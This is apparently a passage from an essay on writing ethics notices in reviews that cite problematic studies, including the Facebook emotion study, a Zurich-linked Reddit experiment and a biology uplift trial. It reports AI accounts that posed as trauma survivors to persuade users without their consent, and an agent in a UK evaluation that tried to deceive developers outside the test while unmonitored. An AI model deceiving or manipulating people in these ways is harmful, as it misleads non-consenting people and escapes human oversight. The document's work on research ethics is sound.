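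The editors' notice on the Facebook study is a good example in some respects. It identifies the problem, gives both sides of the argument about consent, and leaves the finding available. But it is written for people who know research regulations, and a general reader would learn more from being told that nearly 700,000 people didn't know about the experiment. The notice also gives no advice on how far to rely on the result, and people who read about the finding in a review won't see it. A reviewer who cites the study therefore has to write her own notice.

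Two sentences are enough:

> [Researchers] obtained these results by [what they did, and to whom] without [the consent or permission that research ethics requires]. We cite them only to show [the finding], because [why we could not cite an ethical study instead]. We [left them out of our averages, or report our averages with and without them].

The first sentence covers the AMA's duties to disclose and describe the breach, and the second gives a reason for using the data. Whether the review meets the duty to pay respect depends on its wording. "Users who had not agreed to take part" is more respectful than "subjects" and more accurate than "participants". An expression of sympathy is unnecessary and could sound insincere if the reviewer then uses the data.

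For the Reddit experiment, a finished notice could read:

> Researchers linked to the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of a Reddit forum without the consent that research ethics requires. The accounts sometimes posed as trauma survivors. We cite the experiment only to show that a small team could keep such accounts active for four months, because studies with consent could not test this. We have left its success rates out of our averages.

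If the facts are in dispute, the notice should say so. "The authors did not report whether participants consented" is fair when nobody knows, but "without consent" could falsely accuse the authors.

### Trying the procedure on the Reddit experiment

Suppose a government wants a review of the risks of AI persuasion. Under the sample rule, the review would leave the Reddit experiment out of its averages because the researchers deceived people who had not agreed to take part. What the researchers did is well documented, although the university and the moderators disagree about how serious the wrong was.

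The success rates fail the next three tests for most purposes, as explained earlier, but the bots' four months of activity and the account bans pass them.

Citing the abstract adds little harm as long as the reviewer doesn't reprint the bots' replies. She should cite it with the notice above and mention that it contains success rates she has not relied on. The abstract omits the account bans, so she has to cite news coverage for those.

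Reasonable reviewers could still reach other conclusions. One might think that persuasion works so differently on people who don't expect it that experiments with consent are no substitute, and so present the success rates separately, with their confidence intervals and the number of discarded posts. Another might give great weight to the moderators' request that the university prevent publication, and log the study as excluded. The moderators described the experiment publicly and linked to the draft, so they can hardly object to a mention. It is less clear whether they would object to someone quoting the success rates, but a reviewer could ask them.

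To discourage imitators, a third reviewer might refuse to use even irreplaceable facts from the experiment, though newspapers have already published much of what she would leave out.

### The UK incident

The AI Security Institute's incident shows why the rule has to cover more than consent. The Mythos 5 agent targeted software developers who were not participants in the test, so a reviewer who recorded only whether participants had consented would find nothing wrong. She would notice the problem if her quick questions included whether the test affected anyone outside it.

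The wrong was negligence. The institute's report can establish that the attack happened, but not how common such attacks are. Knowing that it happened may be enough for an official deciding whether to require evaluators to isolate their agents.

The reviewer should cite the report for that purpose, without naming the developers or giving any percentage. She should also state that an agent tried to deceive people outside the test while nobody was monitoring live.

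Reviewers might disagree about whether this calls for an ethics notice. Someone who agrees with Marius Hobbhahn that the experiment was reasonable practice could put the same information in a description of the methods, while someone who considers the lack of monitoring inexcusable would want it labelled as a wrong. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because readers would learn the same facts either way.

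Reviewers might disagree more about Anthropic's later replays of the incident. One might see them as contained experiments that wronged nobody and include them without comment, while another might add a notice because they start from the record of a real attack. Adding the notice seems better, since a short clause is enough to explain where the replays came from and warn readers not to apply the results to ordinary runs.

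### The novice biology trial

The novice biology trial raises no concern about consent. The reviewer records that participants agreed to take part and adds no ethics notice, because a notice would suggest wrongdoing that isn't in the record. She then assesses the trial's reliability as she would any other study's and includes the estimates with their wide intervals.

The details may be dangerous, which is a reason to continue to the sixth step. She can report the overall results, summarise the rest without detail, and cite the paper.

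One reviewer might want to include the results for each task because they are already public and help people design safeguards. Another might worry that a table of the tasks where AI helped most, compiled from six such trials, would also help an attacker. They could agree to mention task results where a single trial's argument depends on them, but not to compile them across trials.

They might also disagree about the two funders' representatives on the advisory board. Their presence is a conflict of interest, not a wrong done to participants, so it belongs with the description of the trial's funding. Reviewers often overlook such conflicts. Only five of the 118 reviews in the study by Elia and colleagues looked at the conflicts of interest of the researchers whose work they used, and none analysed whether the conflicts had affected the results.
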